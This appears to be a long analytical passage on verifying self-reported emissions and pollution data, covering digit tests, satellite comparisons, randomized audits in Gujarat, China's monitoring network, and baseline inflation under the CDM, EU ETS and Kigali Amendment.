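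The EPA lowered its reporting threshold for lead in 2001, which allowed a further test. The agency's page *Lead and lead compounds lowering reporting thresholds* explains that the public would otherwise have missed releases from plants that handled less than the usual amounts. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used digit tests to study lead reports around the time of the change and found evidence that the reports had become more accurate. They call the improvement a puzzle. But a lower threshold also brings in smaller users of lead, and a wider spread of figures can fit Benford's law better without being more accurate. The best evidence would therefore come from plants that reported both before and after the change.

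*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined total releases from 7,684 sites in areas with past flood disasters and concludes that the data contain no widespread errors or manipulation. The share of figures starting with each digit differed from the share Benford's law predicts by an average of about a third of a percentage point.

The digits cannot support such a broad conclusion. If every plant reported half of what it released, the figures would still fit Benford's law, because multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change the expected pattern. A standard emission factor set at half its true value would cause the same underreporting at every plant that used it. The study also added together each site's releases of all chemicals, so bad figures for lead could be masked by accurate ones for other substances.

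Digit tests are still useful for deciding which reports to check, since they cost almost nothing to run. US regulators worry about fraud in firms' reports and think they are unlikely to detect it, according to *Applicability of Benford's Law to Compliance Assessment* (Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues, 2017), a study of wastewater plants. But the tests need hundreds of figures, so they can't be used to check a single plant's yearly total. They also don't work on hourly readings from one chimney if the readings all lie between 30 and 50, because nearly all of them will begin with 3 or 4.

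### Satellite checks on Chinese power plants

In China, researchers compared the reports of individual power plants with satellite data. Coal-burning plants there have instruments in their chimneys that measure sulfur dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs and causes acid rain. The instruments take readings automatically, but the plants own them. From late 2013, more than 14,000 Chinese firms had to put such readings online every hour.

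On 1 July 2014, China cut the sulfur dioxide limit for existing coal plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. The new limit was 50 in polluted and crowded regions, including those around Beijing and Shanghai. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, studied 256 plants in four provinces from November 2013 to July 2016. They found that reported concentrations fell by about 13 per cent after the limits changed, allowing for seasons and differences between plants.

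They then used a NASA satellite that measures sulfur dioxide in the air below it, averaging its readings within 35 km of each plant. Most Chinese power plants stand close to others, whose emissions would also affect the readings, so the study kept only 35 plants that each made up at least half of the generating capacity within that radius. The study gives its results in log points, which the table converts into percentages.

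| New limit | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg | −28% | −19% |
| 50 mg | −40% | no change |

The satellite should show a smaller fall than the chimney instruments because it also detects pollution from other sources. Where the limit was 200 mg, the two sets of readings agreed more closely for more isolated plants. Among plants with at least 70 per cent of local capacity, both sets fell by about 24 per cent.

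In the stricter regions, the plants reported a larger fall, but the satellite recorded none. If the satellite had detected the same proportion of the reported decline as it did elsewhere, its readings would have fallen by about 28 per cent. The margin of error allows for a real fall of roughly 17 per cent, but a fall of 28 per cent is unlikely. These regions supplied only 190 monthly observations, equivalent to about seven plants, so the result is a strong reason to inspect those plants but weaker evidence about hundreds of others.

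Falsified readings would explain the mismatch. Under the rules at the time, a plant generally faced a lower penalty for false data than for breaking the limit. Plants in the strict regions also sometimes stopped sending readings for a few weeks, reporting that their pollution controls were not working properly. When the readings resumed, they were within the limit much more often than before. Real repairs could have the same effect, but if they had caused most of the improvement, the satellite should have recorded some of it.

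Karplus and colleagues also considered explanations that don't involve false readings. A plant may have shifted work from a monitored boiler to a dirtier, unmonitored one, which would make its reported figures correct but incomplete. The data cannot distinguish this from falsification. Other nearby factories were a less likely cause, because their own monitors showed no significant increase. Leaving out the winter heating months made little difference to the results.

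Not every plant cheated. After the deadline, plants in the strict regions reported an average of 65 mg, still above their limit of 50, and at first they reported exceeding the limit in about half of all hours. Managers who falsified every reading would presumably have reported numbers within the limit.

Satellite comparisons work for large, isolated sources of a gas that disappears from the air quickly. They can help identify a suspicious plant or region, but this comparison could not correct China's national total. The chimney instruments record a concentration, so to calculate emissions an analyst also needs to know how much gas the plant sent up the chimney. China later introduced even stricter "ultra-low" limits. In *Substantial emission reductions from Chinese power plants*, Tang, Qu and colleagues used data from the same kind of chimney instruments and estimated large cuts in emissions.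 Any false readings would make those cuts look larger than they were.

### Carbon reports in Beijing and Hubei

China began testing local carbon markets in 2013. Each year a firm in such a market must hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It first calculates its own emissions, mostly from the fuel and electricity it uses. An outside company, called a verifier, then visits and produces its own figure. Researchers from MIT, Tsinghua University and Wuhan University compared the self-reported figures with the verifiers' figures for 403 organisations in Beijing and 63 firms in Hubei, an industrial province.

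MIT reported that the average discrepancy in Beijing was 17 per cent for 2012 and 4 per cent for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei, where the market opened a year later, it was 6 per cent for 2014 and 5 per cent for 2015. The Hubei figures may understate the discrepancy, because the market covered 164 firms and many of the others had filed no report to compare.

The researchers read 1,612 verification reports from Beijing to find out what had gone wrong. Staff had misread meters, left out equipment or misunderstood which emissions to count. A few firms' figures were up to 1,000 times too high, mainly because staff had confused units. The average number of mistakes per report fell from 3.7 to 1.9 between 2012 and 2015, which suggests that firms were learning the rules.

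The study also looked for signs of cheating. Firms gained by overstating their emissions for 2012, because that figure would determine their free allowances, and by understating them in later years. Errors in the firms' favour shrank over time, as did other errors. For 2015, firms had to choose and pay their own verifiers, which gave verifiers a reason to please them, but firms that switched verifiers did not move to more lenient ones. The city also paid for a second check on about a third of the firms that year and found no manipulation.

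These results are good evidence that most of the early errors were honest mistakes. But verifiers usually spent a single day at a site and worked from the firm's own meters, bills and invoices. Agreement between the firm and its verifier therefore shows that both calculated correctly from the same documents, but it cannot show that those documents are genuine.

Forged documents turned up later in China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021. In March 2022 the environment ministry named four private consultancies for false reporting and negligence. One had forged tests of coal quality and advised power companies to submit fake coal samples, according to S&P Global. The South China Morning Post's *China's environment ministry slams firms for falsifying carbon data* lists similar charges.

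A coal sample matters because of how firms calculate emissions:

carbon dioxide = coal burned × share of carbon in the coal × 44/12

The last term converts the weight of carbon into the weight of carbon dioxide. A power plant that burns a million tonnes of coal containing 55 per cent carbon emits about 2.02 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a fake sample puts the carbon content at 50 per cent, the plant reports 1.83 million tonnes and saves more than 180,000 allowances. An inspector who weighed every delivery of coal would find nothing wrong. These cases show what a one-day check of paperwork could miss, though they do not show that firms in Beijing had cheated earlier.

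### How firms' errors reach a national total

As with China's catch figures, random errors partly cancel out in a national total, but errors in the same direction do not. If 100 plants of equal size each misjudge their emissions by about 20 per cent, some too high and some too low, the total will typically be off by only about 2 per cent. If all 100 use an emission factor that is 20 per cent too low, the total will also be 20 per cent too low.

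A few large plants can also account for most of a total. In the 2024 digit study, releases ranged from 1 pound to almost 886 million pounds. A 1 per cent error in the largest figure would be nearly 9 million pounds, more than thousands of small plants release together. A digit test gives every figure equal weight, so a country's reports can pass even if the largest figure is wrong.

Even if plants underreport their releases, the trend in their reports is accurate as long as they report the same share each year. The EPA's *Toxic chemical releases have declined 21% nationally in 10 years* (2024) compares the inventory's totals for 2013 and 2022. If plants reported 80 per cent of their true releases in both years, the totals would be too low but the 21 per cent decline would be right. The inventory would show the same decline if true releases had stayed constant and the share reported had fallen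 from 80 to 63 per cent. There is no evidence that reporting fell that much, and manufacturers may well have become cleaner. The EPA also pointed to an increase in pollution prevention activities, but that figure also comes from the plants' own reports.

National reports under climate and ozone treaties can repeat errors in company reports, including zeros wrongly reported for HFC-23. Officials can catch some mistakes by comparing firms' reports with other records. After detailed economic surveys, China raised its official figures for coal use from 1998 to 2014, by as much as 14 per cent for a single year. The correction improved the national figures but did not show which firms or local offices had left out the coal.

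## Experiments that changed who checks the report

Comparing a company's pollution report with readings from a nearby monitor can cast doubt on the report, but it seldom shows what would have made the report accurate. To find that out, researchers can change how some companies' reports are checked and compare the results with those from similar companies whose checks stay the same. If a lottery decides which companies get the new rules, the two groups should be alike in other ways, so a large difference between them probably comes from the change in checking.

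### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered the most polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visited each factory three times a year, measured its waste water and chimney gas, and filed a report. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors probably made up some of their readings.

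The rules already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not serve the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for filing a false report. Even so, the regulator trusted the audits so little that its reviews were mostly a formality.

In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly assigned 473 factories to two groups. The old rules continued for 240 factories. The other 233 were each randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

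Near the end of the trial, the engineers also back-checked factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a factory could pass without looking suspiciously clean. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

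| | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Some of the gap under the old rules may reflect real differences in emissions, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day, whereas the back-checks came unannounced. But factories under the new rules also knew the date, and the new rules still cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules had wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

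In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the old and new rules and found that it reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at the factories under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings usually vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and hardly any more factories met the limits than before. This may be because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator cut off power or threatened closure in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per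 cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

Because the new rules were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it was not assigned at random. The reform made reports more accurate but did not lead more factories to file them. Roughly 30 per cent of factories in each group sent no audit, some because they believed the rule did not apply to them.

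### Auditors whom mayors could no longer choose

Until 2011, Italian mayors chose the auditors who examined their towns' accounts. A new law replaced this with random assignment, but each town switched only when its current auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. For a time, some towns had randomly assigned auditors while others still had auditors chosen by their mayors.

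*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared the two and found that the reform led towns to run larger surpluses and repay more debt, mainly because they collected more tax. The effect was largest where auditors had been most at risk of serving the mayor's interests. It was also larger where auditors had more expertise, so choosing auditors at random from a poorly trained pool might achieve less. The study didn't measure the accuracy of the accounts, but stricter auditing is a plausible reason for the improvement in budgets.

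Auditors paid by their clients are not always lenient, as Beijing's carbon market showed. But the city's second checks, like the back-checks in Gujarat, may have kept the verifiers careful. Proposals for auditing AI developers raise the same concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Automatic air monitors in China

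Chinese cities used to collect their own air readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them but judged city officials partly on air quality. A city could leave out its dirtiest hours or report a lower number. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) found that, between 2001 and 2010, about half of the cities reported suspicious figures around the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day".

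The government then connected the stations to a network that sends readings to the capital in real time and raises an alert when neighbouring stations' readings are inconsistent. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the changeover at 654 stations in 123 cities, concentrating on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. The stations kept measuring PM10 with the same equipment and method, so a sudden change in the figures would have to come from the air or from the reporting.

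Cities joined on different dates, with deadlines of 1 January 2013 for some and 1 January 2014 for others. This helps to separate the effect of the season from earlier underreporting. Suppose city A joins on the first date, and its average reading rises from 70 to 110 micrograms per cubic metre. Over the same weeks, the reading in nearby city B, which has not joined yet, rises from 70 to 80 because people burn more coal in winter. The season can explain about 10 of A's 40 extra micrograms. The other 30 were probably already in the air but missing from A's earlier reports.

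On average, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms at the changeover, or 35 per cent of the average level afterwards. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. Reported levels stayed roughly a quarter to a third higher over the following year, compared with the nearest stations that had not yet joined.

Greenstone and colleagues considered whether officials could have distorted the test by joining early, in a season when pollution was falling. The 84 cities that waited for their deadline had less chance to do this, and their figures rose even more, by 57 micrograms. The pattern across pollutants also suggests manipulation. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had little to gain from changing the other figures. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulfur dioxide showed no clear change.

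Of the 74 cities with enough data to test separately, 33 showed a clear jump, and the jump exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 of them. Underreporting was more common in poorer and more polluted cities.

Automation didn't prevent suspicious readings at Chinese power plants, which own the instruments in their chimneys. The city air-monitoring network gave local officials less chance to alter a reading before the central government saw it, and let the government compare each station with nearby ones. Someone could still interfere with the air around a monitor, and Chinese media have reported officials spraying water in front of one.

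### Income that someone else also reports

Danish employers report their workers' wages directly to the tax agency, and banks report interest. Much self-employment income has no such second report. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested how much this second report matters in a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Tax inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, the agency sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

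The audits found that people had hidden well under 1 per cent of the income that a third party also reported, but around 40 per cent of the income that only they reported. The 40 per cent figure may be too low, because even a thorough audit can miss cash payments. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported, presumably because they were already declaring nearly all of it.

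The experiment randomized who was audited, but not which income third parties also reported. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, so the gap between 1 and 40 per cent is not purely the effect of third-party reporting. The absence of any response to the letters is still good evidence that people hid little of the income that employers and banks report.

An employer and a worker could agree to report a lower wage and share the tax they saved. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez explain in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* why large firms seldom manage this. Many employees use the firm's records, and any of them can show the government the true figures. If each employee had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of exposure would be about 5 per cent for a firm with 5 employees and 99 per cent for a firm with 500.

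Checking a report against a second source can also leave part of it unchecked. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority notified almost 8,000 firms that the revenue on their tax returns did not match what others had reported. According to a Cato Institute research brief, the firms declared more revenue but offset nearly all of the increase by declaring higher costs. For example, a firm might raise its revenue from $100,000 to $130,000 and its costs from $90,000 to $118,000, so that its taxable profit would rise by only $2,000.

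The Montreal Protocol's formula has a similar weak point, because it subtracts feedstock from production. Someone would have to check both how much HCFC-22 a plant had made and how much was used as feedstock, for example by comparing the feedstock figure with the plastics maker's purchases.

### From firms and taxpayers to states

In all these cases, governments had the power to enforce the checks. Gujarat could close a factory, Denmark could fine a taxpayer, and an Italian mayor could not insist on keeping the old auditor. Even in laboratory trials such as the one in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), where people report a number they have drawn and either a person or a machine may check it, participants cannot refuse the check. States can refuse inspectors, as North Korea did with the IAEA, and no court can send police to make a government open its files.

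The reforms also depended on a higher authority that wanted accurate figures. China's central government wanted to know what its cities were hiding, and a national authority that wants to know what its chemical plants emit could copy much of the Gujarat scheme. Doing so would help most where states report wrong figures because firms have misled them, but would do little where the government itself wants the false figure. Instruments that sent Soviet whaling catches straight to Moscow would have given the ministry no new information, and the IWC would still have received the altered figures. Such a government also has less to fear from whistleblowers. Whole crews knew about the illegal whaling but had no independent authority at home to tell.

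Outsiders can sometimes set up a second source of data without the state's consent. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of PM2.5, the finest particles, from its own monitor. These typically showed worse pollution than the official figures, partly because China did not yet publish PM2.5. However, Dialogue Earth's *Official air pollution data in Beijing still failing the public* pointed out that the nearest official station often reported less PM10 than the embassy reported PM2.5. PM10 includes PM2.5, so its level can't be lower at the same spot, though readings from monitors some distance apart can differ.

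Greenstone and colleagues credit the embassy's readings with starting the change that led to China's stricter standards in 2012 and then to the automatic network. The 2008 Olympics and celebrities' posts about smog also raised public concern, so it is unclear how much the readings contributed. The readings also had an audience that most treaty data lack, because people in Beijing breathed the air and could see the smog.

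Treaty bodies already apply part of the Gujarat scheme. The OPCW's members jointly fund its inspectors, so a chemical plant cannot choose a lenient one. The observers on Soviet whaling ships, by contrast, came from an industry with its own violations to hide. A treaty body could send a second team to repeat a random share of inspections, but its members would first have to agree to admit the team and pay for it.

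States sometimes accept checks they have resisted. China was reportedly reluctant to let other countries verify its carbon emissions until the 2015 Paris Agreement, which set up a single system for all countries. Equal treatment may have made verification easier to accept. But reviewers under the agreement work mainly from countries' own reports, which is much less intrusive than a surprise visit with measuring equipment.

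More accurate reports might also change states' behaviour less than they changed the behaviour of Gujarat's dirtiest factories, which risked losing their electricity. Most states that exceed a Montreal Protocol limit face a milder response. Factories just over Gujarat's limits also faced a milder response, and they hardly reduced their pollution.

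## Inflated baselines where a reported figure sets an allowance or payment

Firms and governments usually want their reported pollution to look small, but they may want it to look large when the figure will become the baseline for a later limit, allowance or payment.

Suppose a plant emits 100 tonnes of a gas a year but reports 120. A new rule then holds each plant to 80 per cent of its baseline:

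limit = 0.80 × 120 = 96 tonnes

Suppose a rule requires a plant to cut 20 per cent from the baseline it reports. If the plant's true figure is 100 tonnes but it reports 120, its limit is 96 tonnes, and it needs to cut only 4 per cent. If it reports 125 tonnes, its limit is 100 and it doesn't need to cut at all.

A plant can also raise its baseline without filing a false report, by actually emitting 120 tonnes in the reference year. It might run its dirtiest unit for longer, or make extra goods and store them. An inspector could expose a false report by checking the plant's meters, but would find nothing wrong in this case because the records would be accurate. Raising real emissions also does more damage at first than false reporting, because the extra 20 tonnes reach the air.

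### Payments for destroying HFC-23

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let industrialised countries meet part of their emission limits with credits from projects in developing countries. A project earned one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. Plants making HCFC-22 could earn credits by burning their by-product, HFC-23, instead of venting it.

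Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, expanded on a 2007 article in *Nature* and worked out what this was worth to a typical plant. Each kilogram of HCFC-22 came with about 0.03 kg of HFC-23, and the CDM counted 1 kg of HFC-23 as 11,700 kg of carbon dioxide. At €10 per credit:

credits = 0.03 × 11,700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.351

income = 0.351 × €10 = €3.51

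income after the cost of destruction = €3.51 − €0.09 = €3.42

The kilogram of HCFC-22 itself sold for about €1.60, so the waste was worth more than twice as much as the product. By the start of 2008, 19 plants had joined the scheme, making nearly all the HCFC-22 produced in developing countries, and HFC-23 projects had received 55 per cent of the credits issued. The projects later passed 540 million credits, about a third of all CDM credits, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

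Whoever bought a credit could emit an extra tonne at home. This did not raise world emissions if the plant would otherwise have vented the gas, but it did if the plant had made the gas only to destroy it, because the credit then represented no reduction.

The CDM's board had foreseen the danger, so it admitted only plants with at least three years of data from 2000–2004, gave no credits for new capacity, and capped the by-product it would credit at 3 per cent of HCFC-22 output. Wara suspected that plants had inflated their figures anyway. Participants' HCFC-22 output grew by 50 per cent during the reference period, while market analysts had predicted 33 per cent. Their by-product averaged 2.99 per cent of output, almost exactly the cap, although the American company DuPont had cut its own to 1.3 per cent.

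Neither figure proves that plants were gaming the rules. Demand for refrigerant may have exceeded the forecast, and Wara acknowledged that public data could not establish the plants' motives. Individual plants' ratios also varied widely, typically differing from the 2.99 per cent average by about half a percentage point.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) provided stronger evidence. It found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it than in periods when they could. Refrigerant demand is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would have had to rise and fall with the crediting rules. EIA (2010) also reported that several plants' yearly HCFC-22 output matched the amount eligible for credits, though it had previously been lower or more variable. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the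 scheme.

How much the scheme harmed the climate is less certain. Carbon Pulse reported on economists who also found that some plants had raised production in the reference years and received too many credits. But other plants had received fewer credits than their real reductions justified, and the two errors may have roughly cancelled out. Even if the total was about right, buyers would still have paid far more than it cost to destroy the gas. Wara estimated that destroying all of developing countries' HFC-23 would cost about $31 million a year, and expected industrialised countries to pay between €250 million and €750 million through the CDM.

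The payments also gave governments a reason to leave venting legal, because a plant could not earn credits for emission cuts the law already required. China taxed the plants' credit income at 65 per cent instead of banning venting.

The CDM's board suspended its crediting rules for HFC-23 in 2010 after campaigners complained and its own experts investigated, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), one of the groups that complained. The board's 2011 rules cut the creditable by-product from 3 to 1 per cent of output, and in 2013 the EU, the largest buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits. China then paid its plants directly to destroy the gas. IGSD (2024), a research and advocacy group, reports that this subsidy fell from 4 yuan per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2014 to 1 yuan in 2019 and then ended. China required new plants to destroy their HFC-23 from 2015 and banned venting in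 2021. The gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions opened while the subsidy was shrinking, though the timing alone does not show that plants stopped destroying the gas.

### Russia's waste gases

Russian plants earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, which left much of the oversight to the country hosting the project. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined three large Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulfur hexafluoride, another very strong greenhouse gas.

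In 2011 all three plants removed safeguards from their project documents and began generating more waste gas than ever before, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that output of their main products did not rise to match. Higher demand for refrigerant therefore cannot explain the extra waste, as it might have at the CDM plants.

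The plants' readings may still have been accurate. Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that researchers could not prove fraud but could point to the immediate increase in waste gas when it began to earn credits. A Russian carbon-market specialist rejected the criticism. Even so, a simultaneous jump at all three projects, just after the safeguards ended, is hard to explain without the credits.

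Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, concluded that about three-quarters of the credits across the whole scheme probably represented no additional reduction. Inflated waste gas was one reason, and another was that owners could claim credits for projects they would have carried out anyway.

### Spare allowances in the EU carbon market

In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave factories and power stations most of their allowances free, based largely on past emissions and expected growth. Governments generally had no verified past figures for individual plants, so they asked the firms. Like those in Beijing, these firms stood to gain by overstating their past emissions.

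In spring 2006, governments published the first verified emissions figures, which were lower than traders had expected, and the price of an allowance fell by more than half within weeks. Ellerman and Buchner (2008) calculated in *Over-allocation or abatement?* that emissions over 2005 and 2006 were about 3 per cent below the allowances that governments had handed out.

A surplus can arise in several ways. Suppose plants receive 100 allowances and emit 97 tonnes. If they would have emitted 100 tonnes without the market, they have made a real cut of 3 tonnes. If they would have emitted 97 tonnes anyway, governments gave them three allowances too many. If they would have emitted only 95 tonnes, they received five too many and emitted 2 extra tonnes, perhaps in the hope of a larger allocation in the next phase.

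Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used earlier industrial data to estimate what each country would have emitted without the market. They concluded that some countries had received too many allowances and that real cuts had also taken place. They also found "emissions inflation", their term for actual emissions being higher than the model predicted, not for false reporting by firms.

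Some firms may well have exaggerated their figures, but such comparisons can't show whether they did, because optimistic forecasts would also have left plants with spare allowances. A small forecasting error would have been enough to produce the surplus. If a government expected emissions to grow by 1 per cent a year from 2002 and they stayed flat, it would have issued about 3 per cent too many allowances by 2005.

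### HFC baselines in developing countries

When the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to limit HFCs at Kigali in October 2016, they based industrialised countries' limits mostly on HFC consumption in 2011–2013. For most developing countries they chose years that still lay ahead. EFCTC's *Kigali Amendment* gives the formula, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent:

baseline = average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline

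These countries therefore knew more than three years in advance that higher consumption would earn them a higher limit. Consumption had to stay at or below the baseline from 2024, and must fall by 10 per cent in 2029, 30 per cent in 2035 and 50 per cent in 2040. A country that consumed one extra tonne in each reference year would raise its baseline by one tonne. Between 2024 and 2044, those three tonnes would earn it:

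(5 × 1) + (6 × 0.9) + (5 × 0.7) + (5 × 0.5) = 16.4 tonnes of extra allowance

The treaty's consumption formula counts imports whether or not anyone uses the gas, so an importer could raise the baseline by stockpiling it.

Reported HFC quantities fit this pattern. World consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary. Developing countries' production and consumption peaked in 2022, the last baseline year for most of them, and fell in 2023, before any of their limits applied. A draft of the same briefing calls the early fall a significant achievement, but reported quantities would also have fallen if firms had built up stocks in 2022 and used them the next year.

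HCFC-22 is a useful comparison because developing countries' HCFC baselines date from 2009–2010, so producing more in 2022 could not raise them. The table shows developing countries' production, excluding feedstock, from the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's technical experts.

| Year | HCFC-22 production (ODP tonnes) |
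|---|---|
| 2019 | 16,057 |
| 2020 | 12,801 |
| 2021 | 11,609 |
| 2022 | 12,612 |
| 2023 | 11,380 |
| 2024 | 11,368 |

HCFC-22 production also rose by roughly 9 per cent in 2022 and fell by roughly 10 per cent in 2023. Recovery from the pandemic could explain the rise in both kinds of refrigerant. The comparison is imperfect because a tighter HCFC limit took effect in 2020. It still weakens the argument that only a deliberate build-up could have produced the HFC peak.

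China is the largest producer, so its conduct matters most. According to EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, China consumed HFCs equivalent to 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, or 85 per cent of its baseline. Even after the 10 per cent cut in 2029, it could consume about 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023. But VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total* cites a 2021 Chinese notice that froze production capacity for five common HFCs two years before the treaty required it. A government trying to inflate its baseline would have had little reason to do that. Still, companies could raise output at their existing plants, and they had a motive to do so if they expected officials to allocate future quotas according to past output.

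Much of the spare room in HFC limits comes from the formula that sets them. Negotiators added 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline to the HFC baseline because developing countries had to cut HCFCs to that level by 2020, and HFCs would replace many of them. But Green Cooling Initiative's *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement* (2021) points out that many countries had cut HCFCs much faster, with money from the Multilateral Fund. TEAP's figures imply that developing countries' HCFC production in 2020–2022 averaged only about half its baseline. A country can therefore receive a generous HFC limit even if it reports every tonne correctly and imports nothing extra.

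### Baselines that are too low

The pandemic could also have lowered baselines. Lockdowns reduced building work and trade in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 the treaty's members asked developing countries for consumption figures from 2018 onwards so the members could consider this effect. EIA (2025) counted 14 countries whose latest reported HFC consumption was above their baseline, 11 of them by at least 25 per cent. The members have put off judging one of the 14, Saint Lucia, until its 2026 data arrive.

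Other baselines were wrong because officials missed imports or made mistakes. The table shows three countries' average HFC consumption for 2020–2022, calculated from yearly figures that the Ozone Secretariat published in August 2026.

| Country | First reported (tonnes CO2e) | Proposed correction (tonnes CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 326,000 | 592,000 |
| Belize | 444,000 | 105,000 |
| Mali | 80,000 | 1,174,000 |

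Mali wants to raise the average used to calculate its baseline almost fifteenfold. Its present baseline is 399,935 tonnes, of which about 320,000 must come from the HCFC part of the formula. The proposed correction would raise the baseline to about 1,494,000 tonnes. Mali reported consuming 1,571,571 tonnes in 2025, nearly four times its present limit and about 5 per cent more than the proposed baseline.

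As with Mozambique's corrected figure, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Mali's correction is honest or merely convenient. The new figures are at least consistent with the country's recent consumption. If the old ones were right, its HFC use would have grown about fifteenfold in three years.

A better test for deliberate build-up will be possible once countries report their 2027 figures, which are due in September 2028. Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia have later reference years, 2024–2026, and their limits start in 2028. If the reference years encouraged stockpiling, consumption in these countries should rise up to 2026 and drop in 2027, while neighbours with earlier reference years should show no such drop.

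### Ways to protect a baseline

The simplest protection is to choose reference years that ended before anyone proposed the limit. Firms can't increase their production in years that have already passed, although they could still misreport what they produced. The HFC reference years for industrialised countries came close to meeting this condition, because although they were during the seven years of negotiations, nobody knew then which years would count. A limit on AI computing power set as a share of past use would need the same precaution.

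Old reference years have drawbacks, however. A government may never have collected the data, or the chosen year may be unrepresentative. CEEW, an Indian think tank, lists scarce HFC data among the threats to the Kigali Amendment, alongside inflated baselines. The Kyoto Protocol used 1990 for most countries, and Russia's economy shrank so much afterwards that its emissions stayed far below its limit without any climate policy. Fast-growing countries have the opposite objection, that an old baseline would limit them to what a smaller economy needed. Averaging over more years would reduce the effect of an inflated or unrepresentative year. Thirty extra tonnes in one year raise a three-year average by 10 tonnes but a ten-year average by only 3.

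A benchmark replaces a plant's own past emissions with a standard amount per tonne of product. Schneider proposed a strict one for HFC-23, and from 2013 the EU based free allowances for industry on the cleanest tenth of plants making each product. A plant then gains nothing from high emissions, but it may still gain by producing more or overstating its output. Under the CDM's 1 per cent benchmark, at the old credit price of €10, each kilogram of HCFC-22 would have earned about €1.17, nearly three-quarters of its sale price. The benchmark therefore also needed a limit on how much output could earn credits.

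Paying only what destruction costs removes that incentive. Wara suggested doing this through a fund modelled on the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, and the Multilateral Fund itself has since approved projects to destroy HFC-23 in Argentina and Mexico. A plant can still exaggerate its costs, but invoices for an incinerator are easier to check than a claim about how much gas the plant would have made without the scheme.

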